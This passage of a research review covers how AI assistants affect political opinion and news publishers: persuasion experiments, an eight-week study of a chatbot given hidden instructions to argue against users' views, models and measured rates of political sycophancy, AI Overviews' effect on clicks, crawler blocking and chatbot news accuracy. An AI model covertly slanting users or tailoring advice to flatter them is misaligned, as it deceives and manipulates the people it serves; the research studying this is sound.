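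The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. In the final round of tests, the leading commercial models shifted people's agreement by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In the part of the research that followed people up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

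The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an answer that impresses a user with its many facts may be less reliable.

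Opinions of candidates are harder to move than opinions on issues, at least in the United States. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. Similar experiments during elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points. The American shift was presumably smaller because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

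In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the political conversations. The experiments show what a chatbot can do when someone discusses politics with it for several minutes, but not how often people have such conversations when they use an assistant for their own purposes.

### Eight weeks of covert slant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from their existing assistant. They used the new chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began so that it would be familiar.

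The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, the group of 632 also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about work and money.

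The covert slant reached people less often than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the final share to 60%. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words.

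The table compares the two treatments. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert slant | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in view, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

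The covert slant's effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and only in a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no clear sign of one building up. The open conversation had about ten times as much influence on the same issue in the same population.

Velez and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The chatbot rarely had an opening to argue, even on a subject chosen to produce openings, and a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. They add that a company could have its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users would then be more likely to notice. Even in this study, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

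They did not send it significantly fewer messages, though. Sinclair's viewers also stayed after the news changed, but the researchers paid participants for every week in which they had at least ten conversations. The experiment therefore can't show how many ordinary users would leave.

### How both results can be true

Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations among the people the argument reached. Missed opportunities to make the argument therefore explain a factor of roughly two in the tenfold gap.

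Timing may explain another large part of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have read the argument weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is twice the covert effect on the people it reached. The rest could easily be because the covert chatbot said less about basic income, using 54 words where the open one used 212. This is only an approximation, because the rate of fading comes from research on other issues in another country, but it suggests that the results of the two kinds of experiment are compatible.

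Exposure time also helps to explain why Fox News had more influence. Participants saw two or three covert remarks on average over the eight weeks, which would take less than a minute to read. The typical difference in channel position that Martin and Yurukoglu studied adds 20 minutes of viewing over the same period, and people who watch Fox News have chosen a channel largely about politics. The Fox News audience also had years to change.

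Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues, where people already know which side they are on. They also note that the people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. Such conversations are fairly rare. According to Anthropic data they cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and just under 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues in general.

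A small effect on each user can still matter if one company has many users. If a covertly slanted assistant reached a fifth of voters and moved their vote by one point, the central estimate for the basic income question, the national result would change by 0.2 points. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News had about that effect nationwide in 2000, and that election was close enough for it to be decisive. However, the confidence interval for the basic income estimate includes zero, and a presidential vote would be harder to move than an opinion on basic income.

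The experiment also tested only one method, adding an argument to conversations about something else. An owner could instead slant the answers to users' own political questions by choosing which evidence to include. An earlier trial on the same platform came closer to testing this. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented only its benefits for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and after nine weeks the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Covert slant therefore seems able to influence people who come with a question, at least for a time. Even a brief effect could matter when a voter asks an assistant about a ballot measure the night before an election.

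Warning people about a chatbot can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and first told some of them that it was biased against their party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and the people who received it argued back more. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found in experiments that a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade cut the change in people's views by about half. It had no significant effect on their general trust in AI.

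Given these results, a secret slant is risky for a company because discovery would weaken its influence and drive some customers away. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was arguing for the consensus view among economists, so a politician who calls an accurate assistant biased can also make it less useful to the people who believe him.

### Advice that follows the user's politics

An owner who slants an assistant in one direction will annoy the users who disagree, but can avoid this by having the assistant agree with each user. A newspaper has to print the same edition for all its readers, but an assistant can give a conservative and a progressive different answers to the same question. If Mullainathan and Shleifer are right that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed, competition for customers would push owners to tailor answers this way.

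*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that has better information than the user about some fact that matters to her. Its objective includes both accuracy and how good she feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. It also makes the advice depend less on the facts.

An invented example shows how this harms even a user who knows about the tilt. She supports a new job-training programme and asks whether it works. An accurate adviser gives it 0 out of 10 if it has failed and 10 if it has succeeded. She can't read the adviser's wording precisely, so her impression may be up to four points too high or too low, but she can always tell failure from success. The accommodating adviser says 7 if the programme has failed and 10 if it has succeeded. She knows that a 7 means failure, but if her impression is 8, she can't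 tell whether the adviser meant 7 or 10. Knowing about the tilt stops her from being too optimistic on average, but she still can't always tell failure from success because the adviser's two ratings are too close together.

A user who doesn't suspect the tilt is worse off, because she takes 7 as evidence that the programme is fairly good. An opponent of the programme, who hears 0 if it has failed and 3 if it has succeeded, becomes more certain that it is a waste of money. Both users asked about the same facts and now disagree more. Egorov and Sonin find that accommodation can polarise people in this way.

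They also find that the distortion matters most when people's beliefs differ from what they would like to be true, and least when the two match. For example, an agreeable adviser can talk someone who favours more immigration out of her suspicion that it lowers wages. The usual idea of an echo chamber, in which a medium reinforces what people already think, does not cover this case. In the model, better-informed users also receive more informative and less slanted advice, so an assistant of this kind would serve the least-informed users worst.

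*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents a simple model with a more reassuring result. Two users hold opposite beliefs, and an AI prefers to slant its message towards each user's side. On average, the advice still brings their choices closer together, and the flattery doesn't distort those choices. One would expect this if users know how much the AI slants its message and correct for it, as they would with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The difference between the models therefore depends on whether users recognise flattery and whether assistants slant by a fixed amount or become vaguer about unwelcome facts, both of which researchers can measure.

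*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports rates for several kinds of political sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On questions about welfare, the rates for ten models from different companies ranged from 63% to 93% for "normative" sycophancy and 62% to 81% for "framing", but only 2% to 18% for "selection". The labels suggest that models often adapt their value judgements and how they present an issue, and much less often the material they include. If so, current assistants are some way from the worst case in Egorov and Sonin's model, though a user who checks every fact in an answer could still miss a sympathetic framing.

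Accommodating slant is also harder for outsiders to detect than an owner's slant. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for changes in its political slant. This would probably catch an instruction that applies to everyone, but it would miss an assistant that leans left for some users and right for others, because an auditor with a new account has told the assistant nothing about her views. Egorov and Sonin propose asking the same question while separately varying what the user says she wants and what she says she believes. The differences between the answers then show how closely the assistant's advice follows the facts, even if the auditor doesn't know the facts.

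## Google's AI Overviews: what answers without clicks do to publishers

An assistant can harm newspapers even if its answers have no slant, because people who read an answer may not open the articles it draws on. In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. These are AI-written answers shown with search results, along with links to some of the pages they draw on. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

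Newspapers lost search traffic after Google launched AI Overviews, but that alone is weak evidence that AI Overviews caused the loss. Zhao and Berman (2026) point out in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that Google also updated its ranking of websites in August 2024, so the loss could have more than one cause.

### Removing the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by hiding Overviews from some people but not others. In January 2026 they recruited American Chrome users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 1,065 participants each used a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For another 396 it changed nothing. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in both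 groups said they had noticed no change or were unsure.

The extension also recorded when Google had produced an Overview that it then deleted. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the two groups on the searches that triggered an Overview, about 42% of the total, and separately on the searches that did not. Their April 2026 draft gives these averages:

| Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews removed |
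|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, where Google produced an Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

When an Overview appeared, it reduced clicks by 38% and increased searches without a click by a third. In the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen put these effects at 39.8% and 34.5%. On searches without an Overview, the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, as one would expect if the extension had no other effect.

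The last row is the better guide to what websites as a whole lose. Clicks across all searches were just under a fifth lower, a smaller drop than for searches with Overviews, because most searches had no Overview. The loss will grow if Google shows Overviews more often. The two groups made about the same number of searches, so extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks.

More than 80% of Overviews appeared at the top of the page, where they cut clicks on the first ordinary result by about half. Overviews further down had no measurable effect on clicks, but Google may place them lower for different kinds of question, so position may not explain the difference. Clicks on advertisements hardly changed, so Google does not seem to have lost revenue because of the Overviews.

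The links inside Overviews replaced few of the clicks publishers lost. In the experiment, they supplied about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 Americans and reports that users clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview.

Participants without Overviews rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it just as highly as those who had them. This weakens the case that Overviews are useful enough to justify the lost clicks. People with Overviews who clicked through to websites also stayed there no longer than people without them, although Google has said that Overviews send websites better visitors.

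Overviews may have helped users even though the survey measured no gain. It asked about Google in general, although fewer than half of a participant's searches had changed. Someone who saved 20 seconds on each of 40 searches might still give the same rating on a five-point scale. Even so, if people valued Overviews highly, more of them would probably have noticed that the feature was gone.

The experiment lasted two weeks and covered only desktop computers and people willing to install research software. It included all kinds of searches, so the effect on news could be larger or smaller. The Reuters Institute reports that Google restricts Overviews for breaking news but shows them for background questions about the same events. A newspaper's report on last night's council vote may therefore lose fewer clicks than its explanation of how the city's debt grew.

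Other studies agree that Overviews reduce visits. Liu cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a fall of about 40%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages and estimated a fall of about 15% in page views. This understates the effect on searches that showed an Overview, because many of Wikipedia's readers never saw one.

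Reddit, a discussion website, gained from Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared its other communities with sexually explicit ones, which Google excludes from Overviews but not from ordinary results. After Overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the non-explicit communities rose by 12% relative to the explicit ones. The gain was more than twice as large in communities built on opinion and personal experience, which a summary can't easily replace, as in those built on facts.

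Most political reporting that matters for accountability is closer to the factual kind. A reader who wants to know how the council voted can find out from the Overview, while a columnist with a devoted following might gain readers as Reddit did. But Reddit's advantage may be temporary, since the extra gain for experience-based communities largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, a conversational version of its search that takes follow-up questions.

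Agarwal and Sen assigned their remaining 295 participants to AI Mode and recorded only 0.36 outside clicks per conversation. Many dropped out or installed other software to get ordinary search back, so those who remained were not a random group. AI Mode participants also rated search much lower than the other participants did, which suggests that users would have complained if Google had moved everyone to AI Mode at that point.

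### How often chatbot users click

The Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, not just chatbot users, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who always or often click through is therefore about 4 / 9, or 44%.

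People may overstate how often they click through to sources, because it seems the sensible thing to do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. A visit to another website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many of those ChatGPT sessions had nothing to do with news, and someone who wants help with an email has no source to open. But almost three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another website in those ten months, compared with one in ten for Google.

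Publishers also lose visits when people use ChatGPT instead of a search engine. Shi and colleagues found that households made about 39% fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo five to seven months after they started using ChatGPT. For a household that used to make 100 searches a month, about 31 of those searches would have led to a website. If ChatGPT sessions replaced 39 of the searches, the household would make about 19 visits from search and two from ChatGPT, about a third fewer in all.

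This calculation is rough because the searches that ChatGPT replaces may never have produced many visits. Households also chose when to start using ChatGPT, perhaps because their needs had changed. They had no control over when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. When it did, Shi and colleagues detected no overall change in ordinary searches, although households that had searched little before did cut back.

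### Which outlets still get visitors

AI services send their remaining visitors to a narrower set of news outlets. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, followed estimated referral traffic to 8,082 news and media websites from 2022 to 2025. They measured concentration with a standard index:

concentration = 10,000 × sum over sites of (share of visits)²

The concentration index is 1,000 when ten sites each receive a tenth of the visits. In 2025 it was 57 for ordinary search, the same as if 175 sites had shared the visits equally. For the AI services it was about three to eight times as high, from 166 for Grok (equivalent to 60 equal sites) to 475 for Perplexity, an AI search service (equivalent to 21).

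Visits from AI services went, on average, to more reliable sites than visits from search, according to ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check. On its scale from 0 (most factual) to 10, the averages for AI services ranged from 1.68 to 2.18, compared with 2.50 for search. The average political slant was close to that of search, except that visits from Claude went to more left-leaning sites.

Some of this gain in quality has little to do with journalism. Newspapers received 24% of the visits from search but only 6% to 13% of those from AI services, which sent far more people to academic journals and foundations. Journal articles may well be more reliable than newspapers, but they don't cover local government matters such as a mayor's contracts.

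Other researchers have reached different conclusions about quality and concentration. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) collected 2.8 million search results and found that AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional search. They studied the links on the page, while Zhou and colleagues studied the visits that followed, so both could be right if people mostly click on names they trust. Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's referrals were less concentrated than Google's overall, but they counted every kind of website, including shops and software tools, so their result is a poor guide to news.

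### Who blocks the crawlers

Publishers can try to keep their work out of AI answers. AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers, and a website can ask a crawler to stay away by naming it in a file called robots.txt. By the end of 2025, about 40% of the sites that Zhou and colleagues studied had blocked at least one AI service from finding or retrieving their pages.

Most of the sites that blocked the services were reliable outlets, the ones an assistant's users would least like to lose. Sites with a high or very high factual rating made up 55% of the sample but 85% to 97% of the sites that blocked each service. Few unreliable outlets blocked anything. An outlet that spends little on reporting has less to protect, and one with a political mission may want assistants to repeat its claims.

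As a result, the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and more right-leaning on average. The quality of the sites users visited through these assistants fell less than the quality of the sites available. The sites Perplexity referred users to became only slightly less factual and were still more factual than those reached through search, apparently because Perplexity relied more heavily on the good sources it still had.

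Publishers also lose visitors by blocking. Zhou and colleagues compared sites that blocked Perplexity with sites that did not, before and after the blocking, and found that it cut referrals from Perplexity by 46% to 48%. Referrals to the two groups had moved in parallel beforehand, so the estimate is fairly convincing.

It is harder to tell where those visitors went. Zhou and colleagues found that when more sites in a size group blocked Perplexity, the others in that group gained referrals, especially among the largest sites. When the share of sites blocking it rose by ten percentage points, the rise came with about 52% more referrals for a site that did not block it. But all sites in a size group faced nearly the same amount of blocking at any moment, so anything else that made Perplexity favour large sites in those months would produce the same pattern. Blocking alone probably does not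 explain the full 52% increase.

### How sensible choices can add up badly

Blocking an AI assistant can be a reasonable decision for a newspaper. The newspaper loses half of what is usually a small number of visitors, and makes it harder for a competitor to reuse its work. An assistant might have ten sources on a state's politics, six careful and four careless. If one careful newspaper blocks it, users will hardly notice. But if all six do so for the same good reason, only the four careless sources remain. The assistant will still answer, so the six newspapers may not get their readers back, and those readers will be worse informed.

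Staying in AI Overviews can be just as bad for newspapers when each gets more clicks by staying but all would get more by leaving together. Suppose six newspapers share the clicks from 100 searches about a city's bond issue, and people click at the average rates Agarwal and Sen found. Without an Overview, the newspapers would share 61 clicks, or about 10 each. With one, they share 38, or 6.3 each, and about three of the 38 come through the Overview's own links. A newspaper that withdrew alone would lose its share of those three clicks and get 5.8, because Google could still write the Overview from the other five newspapers. If all six withdrew and Google had nothing left to summarise, each would get about 10 again.

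Websites have behaved much as this example predicts. Since 31 August 2026, following an order from the British competition regulator, Google has let any site opt out of AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search. Liu checked 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and so seemed the most likely to opt out. After a week, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of them. Liu also examined search results up to mid-November and found no sign that many sites left later.

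Liu could see only whether Google cited a site, not which setting its owner had chosen, and would have missed a publisher that withdrew one section of its website. Eleven weeks is also a short time for a publisher to reconsider. But the result suggests that publishers treat leaving Overviews differently from blocking crawlers. Many have blocked crawlers that bring them few visitors, but hardly any have left Overviews, which bring a few clicks that a competitor would otherwise get.

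### Why better answers can leave people less informed

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model what happens when a technology spreads information better but takes visitors from the people who produce it. They distinguish a competitive effect, in which AI draws attention away from news producers even if it copies nothing from them, from what they call a theft effect, in which it uses their work without paying. If nobody publishes falsehoods, the amount of new reporting is

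reporting = ((1 − *λ*) × *v* / *c*)^(1 / (*ε* − *σ*))

where *λ* is the share of people's news time that they spend away from the producers' own sites, *v* is how much people value new information and *c* is what it costs to produce. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise as a producer reports more (*ε*) and how much extra attention more news attracts (*σ*).

With *ε* at 2 and *σ* at 0.5, the exponent is two-thirds. If time on producers' sites then falls by 20% and nothing else changes, reporting falls by 14%. Because old news loses its value, the stock of useful information eventually falls by 14% too. If an assistant helps people absorb 10% more of whatever is available, they know 1.10 × 0.86, or about 95%, of what they knew before. In *s* = *m* × *q*, the rise in *m* is too small to offset the fall in *q*.

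AI could also make reporting cheaper, for example by searching thousands of pages of council records. In this example, costs would have to fall by 20% to keep reporting at its old level. A cut that large may be realistic for document work, but less so for work that depends on persuading a frightened official to talk.

The model also covers false stories, which cost less to produce than true ones. If 60% of people can tell the difference and they value news as much as those who can't, producers will publish only true stories as long as a false one costs more than 40% as much as a true one. Below that threshold, some start to make stories up. AI can write a plausible false story for almost nothing, so it could push the cost below the threshold even if newspapers lost no readers.

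Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out subscriptions and reputation, both of which reward newspapers for being reliable. They also assume that every producer's information is different. But several newsrooms often cover the same event, as Cagé found in France, so some cuts would deprive readers of very little information. The model is more useful for identifying the conditions under which people become less informed than for predicting that they will.

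Publishers may also change what they write about. In Liu and Zhu's *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026), a publisher divides limited space between information that everyone finds useful and information for a particular audience. A city newspaper, for instance, might use its space to explain the budget or to discuss what it means for cyclists. Readers can also turn to an AI that combines many sources.

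An unreliable AI has no effect in this model. A somewhat better one forces publishers to lower their prices, even though nobody switches to it. Once the AI is good enough to win readers, it takes those least attached to a publisher. Publishers had kept these readers by supplying general information, so they now have less reason to supply it and write more for their loyal audiences. The AI gives a balanced account, but the publishers' content becomes more polarised, in the sense of being more specialised rather than more extreme in its positions. The effect is weaker where more publishers compete.

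Liu and Zhu also consider an AI whose quality depends on what publishers supply. Publishers then have another reason to hold back generally useful information, because publishing it improves a competitor. They can have this reason even before any reader has switched to the AI. If publishers did hold back, local accountability reporting would clearly suffer, because nearly everyone in a city has some use for a report on a corrupt mayor.

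### What publishers have done so far

The evidence up to May 2024 is more encouraging than these models. Zhao and Berman studied 30 large American newspaper websites and found no sign that they had cut back on hiring journalists after ChatGPT appeared. The share of job advertisements for editorial and content work rose. The newspapers also didn't publish more text, which might have been expected if they were filling their pages with AI-written articles. Interactive elements on their pages increased by 68% relative to retailers' websites, perhaps because these are harder for an AI to copy than text.

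About three-quarters of the leading publishers had blocked AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman estimate that a publisher's total visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after it blocked them, and suggest that blocking made these publishers less visible in AI answers. That seems a large effect for 2023, when few people got news from chatbots. Some of the lost visits may have come from programs rather than people, though a smaller panel of human users showed a similar but less certain fall.

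This reassuring evidence on hiring covers only ChatGPT's first 18 months and ends just as Google launched Overviews, whereas the job losses after Craigslist's arrival built up over four years. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Overviews cannot explain all of that fall because they did not exist for the first two years of it. Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026, but a company in difficulty has reason to blame Google rather than its own decisions.

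Users may also be clicking more as they get used to AI answers. AdExchanger reports data from the analytics company Semrush showing that the share of searches with an Overview that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. But by then Google was showing Overviews on many more kinds of search, including some where people may always have clicked more. The experiments are better evidence, and they found large losses in 2026.

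Publishers can also offer AI answers on their own sites. In the autumn of 2024, *The Washington Post* tested this on 37,561 people who searched its website. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer, with links to up to five *Post* articles, above the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that this group opened 18% fewer articles per search, much as Google's users did, but searched 29% more often, so each person opened 6% more articles in total.

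The AI answers also exposed more readers to the same topics. Lee and colleagues counted both the answers that appeared on people's screens and the articles they opened. They found that 55% of the group with AI answers encountered the most widely read topics, compared with 37% of the group without them. They could not tell whether people had read the answers, so the difference in what readers learned may be smaller.

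The *Post* gained because the extra searches took place on its own site, where every answer cited its own articles. When Google writes the answer, readers may ask any further questions on Google too, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. To gain in the same way, a newspaper also needs readers who come to its website to search. The *Post* had tens of thousands of them in 38 days, but a small-town newspaper that depends on Google for its visitors may have very few.

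## Voters who ask chatbots: what they learn and what they are told wrongly

Someone who reads an AI answer without opening the articles behind it learns only what the answer contains. Researchers have studied the effect on political knowledge in two ways. In randomised trials, they give people a chatbot and test what they know or believe afterwards. In audits, they put set questions to chatbots and grade the answers, which shows how often the answers are wrong but not whether anyone believes them.

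### What people learn from a chatbot

The best evidence on general assistants, the kind most people use, comes from Britain. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 adults in the days after the July 2024 general election. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look up political issues or current affairs before the vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

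They then ran a trial with 1,147 people. Each person researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) and did no research on the other two. About half used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the rest used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with a set of true and false statements.

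Doing the research widened the gap between people's agreement with true statements and with false ones by 0.26 points. The chatbot and search groups' gains differed by just 0.02 points, and the chatbot group took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the search group. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two methods work equally well, but their 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could be about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective. The trial makes it unlikely that chatbots left people worse informed than before, at least on the day they used them.

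In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter users' views or to argue for one side. People's beliefs changed about as much as they did with the ordinary version. This is surprising given the large shifts in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The task may explain the difference, since people were looking up facts rather than debating an issue.

A chatbot built for one purpose did better, though it was compared with a duller source, California's 144-page official voter guide for November 2024. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher used GPT-4o mini to build a chatbot that answered questions only from that guide. They assigned each of 1,463 Californians one of three ballot measures and randomly gave them either the chatbot or a web version of the guide. Participants then took a quiz with their source open.

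The chatbot group got 89% right on questions whose answers were deep in the guide, compared with 76% for the guide group. Both groups got about 82% right on questions answered in the first page or two. The chatbot group was also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer, though partly because it gave fewer wrong answers.

A week later, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without either source, and the two groups did equally well. The chatbot had helped people find answers but not remember them. That may be enough for a ballot measure, because Californians who vote by mail can fill in their ballots with the chatbot open. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

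The chatbot group spent 80% longer looking into a question of their own, which the researchers also count as a sign of engagement. But they were no more likely to say they had found the answer, so some of the extra time may have been wasted. A better sign of engagement is that 12% of them went on to open information about another ballot measure, compared with 7% of the guide group.

Young voters with no party affiliation may gain as much. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments that the political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues ran with nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35, most of whom took part close to the 2024 US election. Their purpose-built chatbot drew on party platforms, speeches and voter guides to discuss the issues each participant cared about. It improved knowledge of where the parties stood by about 13 percentage points on those issues and about 4 points on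 others. It had little effect on which party participants preferred or how they meant to vote.

Voting advice applications, an older tool, have had more lasting effects. They are questionnaires that match a voter's opinions with the parties' positions. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* reports two experiments during the 2024 British election. Users continued to know how close they were to each party, and their preferences moved towards the advice. BallotBot's users may have forgotten what they learned because they were looking up details for a quiz, while a questionnaire gives its user one memorable result about herself.

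Purpose-built chatbots also avoid tactical voting advice, which a general assistant may give. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to help stop a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. The Republican lost, and both Bass and Raman reached the second round, so the tactical choice between them turned out not to matter. None of the trials above tested advice of this kind, which depends on a forecast as well as on facts.

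### Who would have asked anyway

In terms of the model *s* = *m* × *q*, the trials are limited to measuring what users find (*q*), because researchers recruited people and asked them to look something up, which sets usage (*m*) close to 100%. In the week between BallotBot's two quizzes, when participants had no task, only about one in seven went back to either source.

People who join such studies are also unusual. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters to use the chatbot in their test of covert slant, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who enrolled were more politically engaged than registered voters in general.

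A trial in Benin could measure *m* and *q* together. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, planned to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. A third would get no chatbot, a third would be encouraged to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and a third would get the same chatbot and a fact-checking one. The researchers would pay for the chatbots, and students could use them as much or as little as they liked between 2 April and 15 May, with rewarded quizzes to encourage use. The outcomes include political knowledge, turnout and choice of candidate.

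Only 32% of people in Benin have internet access, and mobile data is expensive. The comparison is therefore closer to a county getting its first newspaper than to a Californian choosing between a chatbot and a website. The trial is registered to end in June 2027, so it cannot yet settle the question.

### Answers about the day's news

Most people in these trials asked about settled matters. Recent news is harder for a chatbot because it has to find a report on the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 150 questions a day for two weeks in February 2026 about articles that the BBC had just published in six languages. Each of the 2,100 questions had five possible answers. The last column comes from a smaller test, in which the researchers put a factual mistake into questions about US and Canadian news.

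| Chatbot | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions containing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested |

Scores above 90% on multiple-choice questions about events a few hours old are a large advance on earlier systems, but people don't normally give a chatbot five possible answers to choose from. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions both ways, and the average score fell from 87% with the options to about 70% without them. Grok 4 lost 13 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11.

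Chatbots seldom misunderstand the right article once they find it. Only 3% of the errors happened that way, while over 70% happened because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a similar article with different details. With web search off, the chatbots answered 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions correctly. The quality of an answer about the news therefore depends heavily on what reporting exists and whether the search finds it.

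This also explains much of the gap between languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots used English reports that put the figure at 10% to 12%. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have exaggerated the problem. The BBC's Hindi service also carried more local stories, and chatbots were less accurate on those in every language.

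A publisher that blocks AI companies' crawlers can keep its name out of chatbots' answers more easily than its news. The BBC tells these crawlers not to visit its site, and Claude never cited it, while GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers. Yet Claude answered 90% of questions about BBC articles correctly, and GPT-5 85%, because other websites carried the same facts. Presumably some of those outlets had done their own reporting and others had rewritten somebody else's.

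### Questions that contain a mistake

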